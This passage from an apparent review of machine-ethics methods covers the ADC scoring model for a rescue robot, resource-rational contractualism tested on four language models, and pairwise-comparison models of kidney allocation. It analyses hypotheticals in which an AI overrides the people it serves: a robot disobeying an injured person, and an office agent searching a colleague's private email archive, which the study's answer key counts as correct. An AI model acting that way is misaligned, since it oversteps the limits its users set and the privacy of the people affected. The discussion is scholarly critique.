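Continuing the search wins under both sets of weights. Pflanzer and colleagues try no others, but the result can be worked out for any weights. Obeying scores one point higher than searching on the agent and two points lower on the consequence, so it wins only if wA is more than twice wC. With a deed weight of 0.3, for example, the agent would need a weight of at least 0.47, which leaves no more than 0.23 for the consequence. Few rescue services would give a robot's character more than twice as much weight as the number of people it saves.

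The deed scores are harder to accept. The robot gets a 4 for amputating a conscious person's leg, whether or not the person consented. Pflanzer and colleagues explain that the robot that had consent did not save more people, but the number of people saved is a consequence, already counted in C. Similarly, they take a point off the agent score for disobeying an order, although disobedience looks more like a deed.

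All three deed scores are equal, so the deed weight cannot change the ranking on its own. A strict deontologist who set wD to 1 would get a three-way tie, even though consent ought to matter a great deal in this case. If amputating without consent scored 1 as a deed, M for that option would fall from 3.6 to 2.7 under the balanced weights.

### Deciding before the outcome is known

The scores for consequences depend on hindsight. While the robot is still in the building, it is unclear whether anyone is left to find or whether the roof will hold. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people could score the consequence afterwards, to evaluate the robot, or that the robot could predict it with an acceptable degree of error. The robot can use only the prediction to decide what to do, because the other score comes after it has acted.

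They do not work out what a prediction would change, but their formula makes it easy to do. Suppose that searching has a probability *p* of saving everyone, which scores 5, and otherwise ends in disaster, which scores 1. The expected consequence score is then 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. If obeying still scores 3, searching wins when

*p* > 1/2 + wA/(4wC).

The robot disobeys only if it puts the chance of success above about 0.69 under the balanced weights, or about 0.58 under the outcome-heavy weights. The published example doesn't show this requirement because its search is bound to succeed. A robot that estimated a 50% chance of success would obey under either set of weights.

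Obeying may also deserve more than a 3, which it got because two people turned out to be still inside. If the building was otherwise empty, leaving at once would save everyone and score 5. If the robot assigns equal probability to both cases, obeying averages 4. Searching then scores higher overall only when its chance of success exceeds 0.94 under the balanced weights or 0.83 under the outcome-heavy ones. So even with the same weights, the robot's estimate of whether anyone is left inside can decide whether it overrules an injured person.

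*Morality on the road* notes that its experiments told participants what actually happened, whereas a car has to act on risk. A bad outcome can also lower the agent's rating, because people may see an unlucky driver as more reckless. In *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, Cecchini and Dubljević avoid some of these problems by defining agent, deed and consequence for automated driving as driving style, compliance with traffic rules and the distribution of risk. A car can estimate how it spreads risk among road users before it moves. They suggest separate ethical settings for each component.

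### What does a score of 4 mean?

Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are arbitrary and that they provide only examples, not a scale. This is a serious gap because a weighted average is meaningful only if going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 4 to 5, and if a point for character is comparable to a point for lives saved.

Small changes to the scores can reverse the result. Suppose a different rater gives the disobedient robot 3 instead of 4 for character, and gives the outcome of leaving early 4 instead of 3 because the robot could not have known about the other two people. Neither change is unreasonable, but under the same balanced weights, obeying would then beat searching by 4.3 to 4.1.

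Lozano suggests a procedure that could help. Designers would write many scenarios, varying the agent, deed and consequence in each. Experts would score every component independently and give their reasons, then meet to discuss the cases. Developers would train a system on the results, and the experts would review its recommendations. A deed score of 4 would then at least mean "about as good as these cases", and a nurse or rescue worker could look those cases up. The discussions might also have exposed the equal scores for amputation with and without consent. But the formula depends on how far apart the cases are, and experts can agree on a ranking without agreeing on those distances.

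Scoring the agent also requires deciding whose character counts. In the collapsed building example, Pflanzer and colleagues score the robot's. Earlier in the paper, they give a different example of a question about agents, which is whether a particular person is more worth saving. Answering that means judging the victim, which many people would not want a rescue robot to do.

NC State's *How to Make 'Smart City' Technologies Behave Ethically* (2025) gives the example of a traffic system that should change the lights for an ambulance with flashing lights, but not for a driver who has put flashing lights on his own car to get through traffic. The requests look alike, so the system has to work out who is making them. Each of the three readings of "agent" may be useful in some system, but a designer who mixes them up will produce scores that nobody can interpret.

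Even when the agent is clearly the robot, its character could mean its goals, its manner or its designers' intentions. Pflanzer and colleagues cite research in which people saw a security robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity when told it was programmed to favour self-sacrifice over self-protection. People are evidently willing to judge a machine's character, but they may be judging the description they were given.

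### When a good outcome cancels a terrible deed

Unlike the stricter verbal rule, the formula lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. Under the outcome-heavy weights, an option with the worst possible agent and deed scores and a perfect outcome (A = 1, D = 1, C = 5) gets 0.2 + 0.2 + 3.0 = 3.4. The robot gets the same score for amputating without consent and carrying two people to safety.

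Pflanzer and colleagues present the verbal rule and the formula in the same paper but do not discuss this conflict between them. The formula would determine what the robot does, so a team that read only the verbal rule would expect the robot to be much more cautious than it would be.

Raising the deed weight is not a good solution because it would remove the balance between theories that was meant to be the model's advantage. wD would have to exceed 0.8 to guarantee that an option with a deed score one point higher wins regardless of the other scores. Character and consequences would then share a weight of less than 0.2 and would matter little except when deed scores were close.

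A minimum score works better. The system could first reject any option whose deed score is below, say, 2, and then use the formula to rank the rest. Arkin's governor for military robots works in this order. A minimum would exclude the option with the perfect outcome and the terrible deed, however many people it saved. A minimum agent score could also stop the system from acting on a request when there is good reason to think it is fraudulent.

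Minimum scores also have drawbacks. If the minimum is 2.0, a deed that scores 1.9 is rejected even though the difference may be only noise. Like other fixed rules, a minimum can block every option, as when a trapped person refuses amputation but will certainly die if left. A minimum also depends on the scores being right. Amputating without consent has a published score of 4, so a minimum would not stop the robot from doing it.

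A less strict fix is to raise each score to the power of its weight, then multiply the results instead of adding them. Under the outcome-heavy weights, the option with the terrible deed would then score about 2.6, and amputating without consent about 3.4. A very low score lowers the overall score sharply, but there is no sudden cut-off. However, the result is harder to explain to a rescue worker than a rule such as "never do this".

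A designer could also write the limits as logic. NC State describes work by Daniel Shussett and Dubljević that restates the ADC model in deontic logic, a formal language for what someone must, may or must not do. A rule in this language could forbid amputation without consent unless the patient is unconscious and will otherwise die. Because the prohibition is not a number, a good enough outcome cannot outweigh it, and anyone can read the exceptions. In October 2025, Shussett said the next step was to test the approach in simulations across several technologies.

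All these repairs move away from how people judge. In the hijack story, people gave 7.7 out of 10 to a greedy man who crippled the hijacker, provided everyone else survived. They evidently let a good outcome make up for a bad motive and a violent act, at least when the victim was an armed hijacker. *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) presents the model as both a description of moral judgement and a guide to it. With a veto, the guide no longer matches the description, because the designer overrules people's judgements to protect someone.

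### A person who answers for the weights

Pflanzer and colleagues respond to the objection that nobody knows the right weights by leaving the choice to a human, who would set the weights, justify them and explain why the system uses one ethical framework and not another. They do not think the formula should settle which moral theory is correct, and they hope their approach will avoid an endless debate over theories. They also hope it will preserve responsibility, since there would always be someone to hold to account. They see this as a form of human-AI teaming in which the human supervises the robot's ethics until such systems prove reliable on their own, if they ever do.

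This is the strongest part of the proposal, because a rescue service could make a named person responsible for the weights, record any changes and ask that person to defend them after an accident. If a survivor asked why the robot ignored their order, the service could at least say how much weight it had given to saving more people.

But the decision also depends on the scores, which the AI system produces. In the collapsed building, changing two scores by a single point was enough to reverse the decision. The person who set the weights could honestly say that she never chose to have the robot overrule an injured patient. To be accountable for the decision, she would also have to approve the scoring method and any minimum scores. The service would also have to decide whose weights to use, because a patient, a rescue commander and a programmer may each want different ones.

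Experiments can inform her choice but don't settle it. For instance, the two experiments on the illness story imply different decisions in the collapsed building. Rescaled to sum to 1, the effects in the first experiment give weights of about 0.27, 0.65 and 0.08. With these weights, obeying scores higher than searching, 4.19 to 4.08. With weights from the second experiment, searching scores higher, 4.16 to 4.11. Designers could also fit weights to people's choices in cases closer to the robot's real work.

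It would help to show a rescue commander what the weights mean in practice. Few people have a view on whether consequences deserve a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, but a commander can say whether a robot should disobey an injured person when it has a 60% chance of getting everyone out alive. With the scores from the example, the robot would disobey under the outcome-heavy weights and obey under the balanced ones. If she disagrees with the result, she can change the weights before the robot enters a building.

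## Approximating what the people affected would agree to

The weights in the ADC formula come from one person, such as a rescue commander, whom the survivors did not choose. Contractualists instead hold that an act is acceptable if everyone it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. This test suits an AI teammate that answers to several people at once. The elderly man, his daughter and the nurse may never share an idea of integrity, but they could still agree on what the care robot should report.

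Philosophers disagree about what makes the conditions for agreement fair. T. M. Scanlon judges an act by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own circumstances. In a tradition that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, often called contractarianism, self-interested people simply strike a deal.

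Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, stay close to the Hobbesian version. People join a contract freely, without deception, manipulation or coercion, because each expects to do better than under their best alternative. Ideal bargainers would have perfect information and unlimited time. No real system has either, so the researchers propose that AI systems approximate the agreement ideal bargainers would reach, choosing case by case among methods that need less information and time.

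Resource-rational contractualism is the idea of approximating what the people affected would agree to. It began as a theory of human psychology, and Levine, Chater and colleagues present it in *Resource-rational contractualism* as a way to unify rules, cost-benefit reasoning and agreement. Kanwal and colleagues measured a moral theory's mistakes against total welfare, but the standard here is what people would have agreed to.

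### Why multiply the gains?

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two people who can create something of value together and must decide how to divide it. They should choose the option with the largest product of their gains, measuring each gain from what that person would get if the talks failed. For N people, the Nash product of an arrangement *x* is

Δu₁(*x*) × Δu₂(*x*) × … × Δu_N(*x*),

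where Δuᵢ(*x*) is person *i*'s gain in utility, a number for how well things go by that person's own lights.

Suppose one arrangement gives two people gains of 4 and 4, and another gives them 7 and 2. A utilitarian would choose the second because it has the larger sum (9 against 8), but the first has the larger product (16 against 14). Multiplying favours even gains, and an arrangement that gives one person nothing scores zero.

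Levine and colleagues give an example with ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving every token to the second person creates the most value, $20, but the first person has no reason to agree. Giving each person five tokens lowers the total to $15 but yields the largest product of their gains (5 × 10 = 50). Levine and colleagues think this split is closer to what most people consider fair, and they cite experiments in which people who divided resources together came close to Nash's solution.

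Before applying the formula, a system must discard any arrangement that leaves someone worse off than no deal, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

### Five ways to find an agreement

Real negotiation is the most accurate method, but it usually takes the most time and effort. Before the man next refuses a tablet, the care robot could ask him, his daughter and the nurse to agree on what it should report. Legislatures and citizens' assemblies negotiate on a larger scale. Levine and colleagues think real negotiation matters most in new situations with many parties, when people need a definite settlement. They leave open how an AI system should recognise such a situation and what information it should gather first.

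In simulated bargaining, also called virtual bargaining, the system predicts what people would agree to if they could talk. People do this too. A hungry office worker who wants one of a colleague's granola bars may wonder what she would say if he could ask her. Doctors may operate on an unconscious crash victim because they presume he would consent.

In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe an experiment in which someone can earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour is out of reach. A model that simulates bargaining predicts that this is acceptable if the neighbour gets a big enough share of the money to have agreed. This model fitted participants' judgements better than models based on rules or on total welfare.

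The third method, universalization, is to ask what would happen if everyone felt free to act the same way. It tests a policy instead of a single act, and it does not require a model of each person's bargaining position. For example, if every care robot kept missed doses secret on request, nurses could no longer rely on any robot's records.

An even less demanding method is to store welfare weights. People decide how much each person's welfare should count, and the system later uses those weights in an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. The system still has to predict consequences, but it can skip the negotiation. Equal weights are a reasonable default, though the right weights may depend on a person's role. For example, a kindergarten teacher puts his pupils' needs ahead of his parents' at work but not during the holidays.

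Fixed rules need the least computation, because the system doesn't have to predict a negotiation or its consequences. For example, the care robot might follow a rule to report every missed dose, but only to the nurse. A useful rule has to be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be right. Levine and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with "Don't do anything!", which always applies but is often wrong, and a rule against robbing a woman in a floral dress at a particular café on 7 May.

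In this theory, a rule stands in for an agreement among the people it affects, and a system can refer back to that agreement to judge when an exception makes sense. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 pm, but every neighbour has consented to a late party on New Year's Eve. Levine and colleagues argue that a system that could take account of both the consent and the ban's purpose could justify allowing the party.

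The order of cost is only approximate. Simulating a negotiation among twenty people may well take more effort than telephoning one daughter.

### "What if everyone did that?"

The best evidence on universalization comes from "threshold problems" (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020, *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*), in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In overfishing, for example, one person with a more powerful hook catches more fish without harming anyone else, but the fish population collapses if enough people use one.

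Taken literally, "What if everyone did that?" would make it wrong to become a dentist, since a society of dentists would collapse. The researchers therefore ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Most people are free to become dentists and have no wish to. Their model gives the probability that someone will judge an act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(nᵢ)] + β)).

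U(0) is everyone's welfare if nobody acts, nᵢ is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and U(nᵢ) is everyone's welfare if they all did. τ controls how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgement, and β sets whether people lean towards approval or disapproval when the outcomes are equally good. If β is 0, the probability of approval is 50% when the outcomes are equally good and about 12% when τ[U(0) − U(nᵢ)] is 2.

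In the main experiments, 20 people on holiday fish in a lake, and one of them, John, wants to use a new hook. The hook would do no harm if fewer than three people used it, but would wipe out the fish if more than seven did. John knows that nobody else will use it. In one version, the others have no interest in the hook, and in another, all 19 would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. The result of John's choice is the same in both, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first version and only 44% in the second (608 people, across this story and four similar ones).

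To check whether participants in the second version had inferred a social norm against the hook, the researchers ran another experiment, with 250 people, in which everyone else was interested in the hook but stuck to traditional fishing out of personal commitment. 51% of participants accepted John's choice when too many hooks would destroy the fish, and 93% accepted it when no number of hooks could. A norm would have been equally strong in both cases, so it would not explain the difference.

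Another version tested whether people considered only John's interests. In it, he runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise his profits even if everyone used it and the fish died. Acceptance still fell from 71% when the others had no interest in the oil to 42% when they did, so participants also considered the fishermen's losses.

Participants differed widely, which these averages don't show. When each participant judged several versions with different numbers of interested people, 55% always found John's choice acceptable and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where letting everyone do the same would start to cause harm. Levine and colleagues do not claim that universalization is the main way people make moral judgements. A designer who built it into a system would be copying a minority of these participants, and would need a further reason to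 think the minority was right.

There is such a reason for software. John can be sure that his neighbours will not copy him, but a company may run thousands of copies of the same office agent. If one copy decides it may cancel a hospital appointment to free a slot for a meeting, the others will probably decide the same in similar cases. Asking what would happen if everyone did it is then close to predicting what will happen.

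### When is a better answer worth its cost?

Levine and colleagues propose that a system choose the method *m* with the highest expected value of

Δu₁(*x*ₘ) × … × Δu_N(*x*ₘ) − C(*m*, *x*ₘ),

where *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method leads to and C is the cost of using it. The cost can include computing, storing a complicated rule and asking people for information.

Suppose a fixed rule leads to a Nash product of 12 and simulated bargaining leads to 16, but we subtract 1 for the effort of applying the rule and 7 for the effort of bargaining. The rule is then the better method, by 11 to 9, even though it gives a worse answer. Bargaining becomes better if its deduction falls below 5.

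Bargaining can also become the better choice even if it takes as much effort as before. If the stakes double for both people, each product quadruples, so bargaining scores 57 (64 − 7) and the rule scores 47 (48 − 1). The same can happen in an unusual case that the rule fits badly. If the rule's product falls from 12 to 9 at the original stakes, bargaining scores 9 (16 − 7) and the rule scores 8 (9 − 1).

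People seem to move from a general rule to a more effortful method as the stakes rise. *Resource rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) found this shift in its participants, though the evidence for language models was mixed. But effort is probably not the whole explanation. A commentary, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), argues that the persistence of rule-like judgements suggests computing capacity alone does not determine which method people use.

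The rule also requires a system to estimate what bargaining would achieve before it has bargained. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how many resources each method uses and how accurate it is. In their experiment, they replaced the calculation with a simple instruction to use rules if the case is standard or the stakes are low, and to simulate a bargain if the case is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate.

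### A test with four language models

The researchers developed their prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to an absent neighbour's property. In the hard cases, the reward is at least $1 million and the damage is slight, such as replacing one flower with a plastic one. In the easy cases, the damage is serious and the reward is tiny, such as ten cents for pouring concrete down the drains.

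The main test used 120 easy and 120 hard stories about AI agents. In one hard case, a project assistant needs an old work email to rescue a launch that would bring the team $1.2 million in bonuses and two years of job security. The email is in the private archive of Chloe, a team member who can't be reached for days, and the assistant knows it generally shouldn't search such archives. The researchers say the assistant should retrieve the email because Chloe would benefit too and would have agreed.

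They gave the stories to DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI o3 and OpenAI o4-mini using four prompts. They measured effort in output tokens, the fragments of text a model generates, because generating more of them raises the price and the waiting time.

| Prompt | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | Nearly perfect | Reasonable | Very few |
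| Apply a few obvious rules | Nearly perfect | Low | Few |
| Simulate a bargain | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |
| Choose between rules and bargaining | Nearly perfect | Between rules and bargaining | Between rules and bargaining |

When prompted to choose a method, the models mostly used rules for easy cases and used bargaining more often for hard ones. This prompt helped o4-mini, the smallest model, the most. In Chloe's case, DeepSeek R1 refused to retrieve the email under the first two prompts and agreed under the other two.

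The researchers wrote the answer key to match the contractualist ideal, so the correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. In the bargaining prompt, they told the models to look for mutual benefit and ignore prior assumptions about rights and virtue. High accuracy therefore shows that the models could apply the standard when told to, but not that the standard is right. The test also cannot distinguish contractualism from utilitarianism, because breaking the rule in the hard cases appears to produce the larger total benefit too. Choices like the one between gains of (4, 4) and (7, 2) would distinguish them.

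The bargaining prompt also told the models to assume that their answer would not necessarily set a precedent. This is a poor assumption for an office agent. Chloe might accept one search of her archive but reject a policy that lets any agent open any archive whenever it predicts that the owner would agree. Simulated bargaining and universalization are both meant to approximate the same agreement, but here they could give opposite answers. The models could choose only between bargaining and rules, so they never had to choose between bargaining and universalization.

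Saving computation is also a weak reason to follow a rule in cases like Chloe's. In Levine and colleagues' 2026 graph, even simulated bargaining averaged no more than about 1,400 tokens a case, a trivial cost next to $1.2 million. A better reason is that rules are predictable. Simulations can also go wrong, particularly when the assistant works for Chloe's manager and has to guess her interests.

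### Who counts, and for how much?

Levine and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say who is "in on the bargain". When parents decide who will pick up the children, for instance, the children may or may not get a say. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, objects that the theory cannot easily explain moral judgements about animals or people not yet born, since neither can bargain.

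The Nash product makes this choice especially important. An arrangement with gains of 4 and 4 scores 16. If the system also counts a bystander who neither gains nor loses, the score falls to 4 × 4 × 0 = 0. A much poorer arrangement with gains of 2, 2 and 1 then beats it with a score of 4. Leaving out people with no stake solves that case, but a bystander who gained 0.1 would still cut the score to 1.6. A designer therefore has to decide who is a party before the formula can give a useful result.

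Utilitarians have to put everyone's welfare on one scale, so comparing gains between people is a problem for them. Ranking arrangements by the Nash product avoids this problem. For example, counting the second person's gains double turns (4, 4) and (7, 2) into (4, 8) and (7, 4). The first arrangement has the larger product both before (16 against 14) and after (32 against 28), but its sum goes from smaller (8 against 9) to larger (12 against 11).

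The rule for choosing a method loses this advantage because it subtracts a penalty for computing from the product. In the earlier example, doubling one person's numbers raises the fixed rule's product from 12 to 24 and simulated bargaining's from 16 to 32. After the penalties are subtracted, simulated bargaining now beats the fixed rule by 25 to 23, although only the unit of measurement has changed. Using the logarithm of the product would fix this, since doubling someone's numbers would then add the same amount to every method's score. But someone would still have to decide how much computing a given improvement is worth.

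The most serious objection concerns people with little or no bargaining power, such as someone trapped in a collapsed building who would accept almost any terms because the alternative is death. In the earlier example, the formula chose gains of (4, 4) over (7, 2). If the second person becomes more desperate, so that having no deal is 2 points worse for them than before, their gains are measured from a lower starting point. The options become (4, 6) and (7, 4), with products of 24 and 28. The formula now selects the second arrangement, which leaves the desperate person worse off than the first would.

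Levine and colleagues acknowledge that a worker with no better option may agree to very low pay and terrible conditions. Under a simple theory of agreement, nothing is wrong with that, though many people think there is. They suggest that people who bargained over rules for a whole society without knowing what position they would hold might settle on more equal terms, an idea close to Rawls's veil of ignorance. Researchers writing in the magazine Nautilus report that people who reason impartially in this way most often want AI to prioritise the worst off, even over a rule that would produce more total benefit by helping the well off.

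A designer could also measure gains relative to what people are entitled to, rather than what they would get without a deal. A care home resident would then start with the right to refuse medicine, and the robot could not count respecting that right as a gain for him. But someone has to settle those entitlements first, because they cannot be derived from the Nash product.

Even with fair entitlements, simulated consent can conflict with a real refusal. The patient who turned down an antibiotic on religious grounds might accept it in a simulation that replaced him with a rational, perfectly informed bargainer. Simulated consent is a reasonable substitute when someone is unconscious or cannot be reached, but it should not overrule a competent adult who has understood the question and refused.

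## Learning moral judgement from people's choices

A designer can learn people's moral weights indirectly by showing them two options at a time, asking which is better, and finding the weights that best explain their answers. Researchers call each such question a pairwise comparison. They have mostly used the method to study whom a driverless car should spare when it can't avoid a crash, and which of two patients should get a kidney.

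The designer chooses the cases and the features that describe them, collects people's choices, and fits a model to predict them. If the system serves more than one person, she also has to combine their judgements. She then tests the model on choices that were not used to fit it.

### Who decides which features count?

The Moral Machine, a website built by researchers at MIT, showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed. Visitors chose which of two groups would die, for example the car's passengers or the people crossing the road. The groups differed in size and in their members' age, gender, health and species. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18 million of these choices, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could choose for the car.

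In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) object that it is unclear how the Moral Machine's designers chose these features, and that visitors could not add their own. People's choices also left their reasons unclear. Someone who spares a child may think that children are less able to get out of the way, or that everyone deserves a chance to live a certain number of years.

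Gros and colleagues started with 11 attributes, based largely on medical ethics. They asked 100 participants to rate how relevant each was in a range of traffic scenarios and to suggest any that were missing. Participants added environmental harm and energy efficiency. Ratings of four attributes, including physical harm and whether the car obeys the law, differed between life-or-death scenarios and everyday ones. Weights learned from life-or-death scenarios could therefore be wrong for everyday driving. The participants were all under 35 and recruited on a campus, so older people might have suggested different attributes.

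In an early study, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 100 members of the public online to name four patient features that should count in allocating kidneys and four that should not. Among features that should count, participants named age 80 times, health-related behaviour 53 times, general health 44 times and dependants 18 times. The researchers kept the top three.

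The researchers acknowledge that their instructions had given age as an example. They also suspect that some people who would have accepted criminal record as a factor didn't think of it when asked about health policy. They then reduced each feature to two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Answers to questions limited to these values don't show how people would treat a 50-year-old.

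Even when people propose a feature themselves, they can disagree about why it matters. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Some thought past drinking mattered because it predicted whether the patient would look after the new kidney. Others thought it made the patient partly to blame. A model could give drinking the same weight for both groups, even though the groups would disagree about a patient who had been sober for ten years.

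### From choices to scores

Freedman and colleagues' three features make eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. They showed all 28 pairs to each of 289 people and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, each option has a score, and the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

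where s_A and s_B are the scores of patients A and B. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. The score is usually a weighted sum of the patient's features. Suppose each dependant adds 0.5 points and two patients are otherwise alike. A patient with four dependants then leads a patient with one by 1.5 points, and the model predicts that people will prefer the first patient about 82% of the time. To fit the model, a computer looks for the weights that make people's actual choices most probable.

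Freedman and colleagues wrote the model with positive scores (p = e^s), so the probability of choosing A is p_A / (p_A + p_B). They set the score of a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank to 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, so people would choose the healthy patient about 81% of the time. A 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer scored 0.003.

Noothigattu and colleagues warn against reading these scores as the value of saving each patient. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, society doesn't necessarily value the young patient nine times as much, because most people might prefer the young patient only slightly. If the scores did measure value, saving one healthy 30-year-old would be worth more than saving seven people, one of each other type, because the seven scores add up to only 0.48.

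Freedman and colleagues avoided that trade-off by using the scores only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. They studied kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In simulations, breaking ties by score left the share of patients matched at about 62%, but the algorithm matched the highest-scoring type of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all the difference occurred among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order hardly changed the matches. The objection to reading the scores as values therefore matters little for breaking ties, but it would matter a lot if an algorithm used them to decide whether to save one person or two.

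### "None or any"

Three of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed cared whether a patient had dependants, but not how many. One explained that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether one child is left or two. A weighted sum does not fit this reasoning because it gives each extra dependant as much weight as the last.

The table shows the probability of choosing the patient with more dependants under each of the two ways of judging, assuming that a person who considers only whether a patient has dependants gives 1.5 points for having any.

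| Dependants | 0.5 points for each dependant | 1.5 points for having any |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 62% | 82% |
| 4 against 0 | 88% | 82% |
| 4 against 1 | 82% | 50% |

No single weight per dependant can reproduce the last column, because any weight that favours one dependant over none also favours four over one.

Participants in the interviews also used other shortcuts. After interviewers said that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, some participants counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Others ignored small differences, such as a two-year difference in waiting time. One gave each patient a point for every feature in their favour, and another thought dependants mattered only if they were young. After struggling with a hard case, one participant simply chose the patient who would gain more years of life.

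Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can represent many of these shortcuts. It first edits each feature, for instance by turning the number of dependants into "none" or "any", or by making each extra year of life count for less than the one before. It then combines the edited features and compares the patients. The model learns the edits from a person's choices, so the designer does not have to guess which shortcuts that person uses.

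Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from axioms about how a person should compare two options. Swapping the patients' places on the screen should not affect who gets the kidney. The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C should determine the probability of choosing A over C. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, some possible rival should give the patient that probability of being chosen. They prove that these axioms require each patient to have a score and the probability of a choice to depend only on the difference between the two scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

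Two further axioms describe how features combine. Under the stricter one, the effect of changing two features together must follow from the effects of changing each alone, so the edited features add up. The looser one lets certain features change how the others count. One participant's answers seem to require the looser axiom. The model fitted to them counted extra decades of life only when the patient had no dependants. It also gave much more weight to the step from no dependants to one than to the step from one to two.

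The axioms exclude some decision rules that people say they use. One of Keswani and colleagues' participants put years of life first and considered dependants only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within five years. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependants, B would gain 16 and has one, and C would gain 12 and has two. This participant would choose B over A and C over B, because each pair is only four years apart, but A over C, because they are eight years apart. No set of scores can put A above C, C above B and B above A. Cousins and colleagues accept that real decisions sometimes break their axioms, which they intend partly as a description of how people would ideally decide.

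### How well do the models predict?

Cousins and colleagues tested their model on data from 55 people in two earlier studies of kidney allocation, who made more than 300 choices each on average. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed known shortcuts. For each person, they fitted the models to 70% of the choices and tested them on the rest, repeating this 20 times. The table gives the average share of test choices that each model predicted correctly.

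| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model clearly beat the single decision tree, but for real people it was no more than one percentage point better than the linear model. Its lead was larger for the simulated decision-makers, whom the researchers had programmed with the kinds of shortcuts it can represent. The real data may also have given it little chance to do better, because patients in the first study had at most two dependants, so nobody had to compare a patient who had four with a patient who had one.

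The main advantage of the two-stage model is therefore what it reveals about how someone decides, more than its accuracy. For one simulated decision-maker, the edits it learned included jumps where patients had any dependants and where they had waited more than six years, matching the programmed rule. Neither jump was easy to see in the linear model or the decision tree. With real people, nobody knows the true rule, so a plausible edit could still be wrong. Cousins and colleagues say they still need to test whether users understand and trust the fitted models.

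### Asking the same question again

Both sets of real choices came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which studied whether people give the same answer when a question is repeated. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers designed three of these pairs to be easy and three to be controversial.

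In the larger study, with 52 participants, people almost never changed their minds about the easy pairs. On the controversial pairs, they gave a different answer from their usual one 12% to 14% of the time. Only five participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

In one controversial pair, the first patient was underweight, would gain 10 years, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second was obese, would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. People chose the underweight patient 53% of the time. A designer can hardly call that choice the public's preference, because opinion was so evenly split and individuals changed their own answers.

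Haste does not seem to explain the changes. For this pair, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they gave their less usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual one. Having more features to compare did not explain the changes either. The best predictor was how close the two patients' scores were under the participant's own fitted weights, and closer scores went with more changes.

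The Bradley-Terry model allows for some of this because it predicts probabilities. If someone chooses patient A over patient B 86% of the time, A's score is about 1.8 points higher. But a survey that asks each question once would record preferences of 86% and 100% as the same answer. Asking only easy questions wouldn't fix the problem, because almost any reasonable weights would predict the answers. A designer needs difficult questions to learn a person's exact weights.

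People may also change how they judge from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. Part of the disagreement comes from having only a few dozen answers per session, because even when the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, the models agreed on only 89% of pairs. The gap between 80% and 73% also understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the researchers fitted the models of different people to answers from all their sessions instead of just one.

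Some changes of mind are improvements. While explaining their reasons, four of Keswani and colleagues' participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work, but then decided it indicated something about quality of life. A survey that recorded only this person's first opinion would have missed their more considered one.

Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high. They also suggest modelling indecision. A participant who changes answers may be indifferent between the two patients, but the choice still matters to the patients. When the model's scores for the two patients are nearly equal, a hospital could treat the model as having no answer and refer the case to a person.

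### Combining people who disagree

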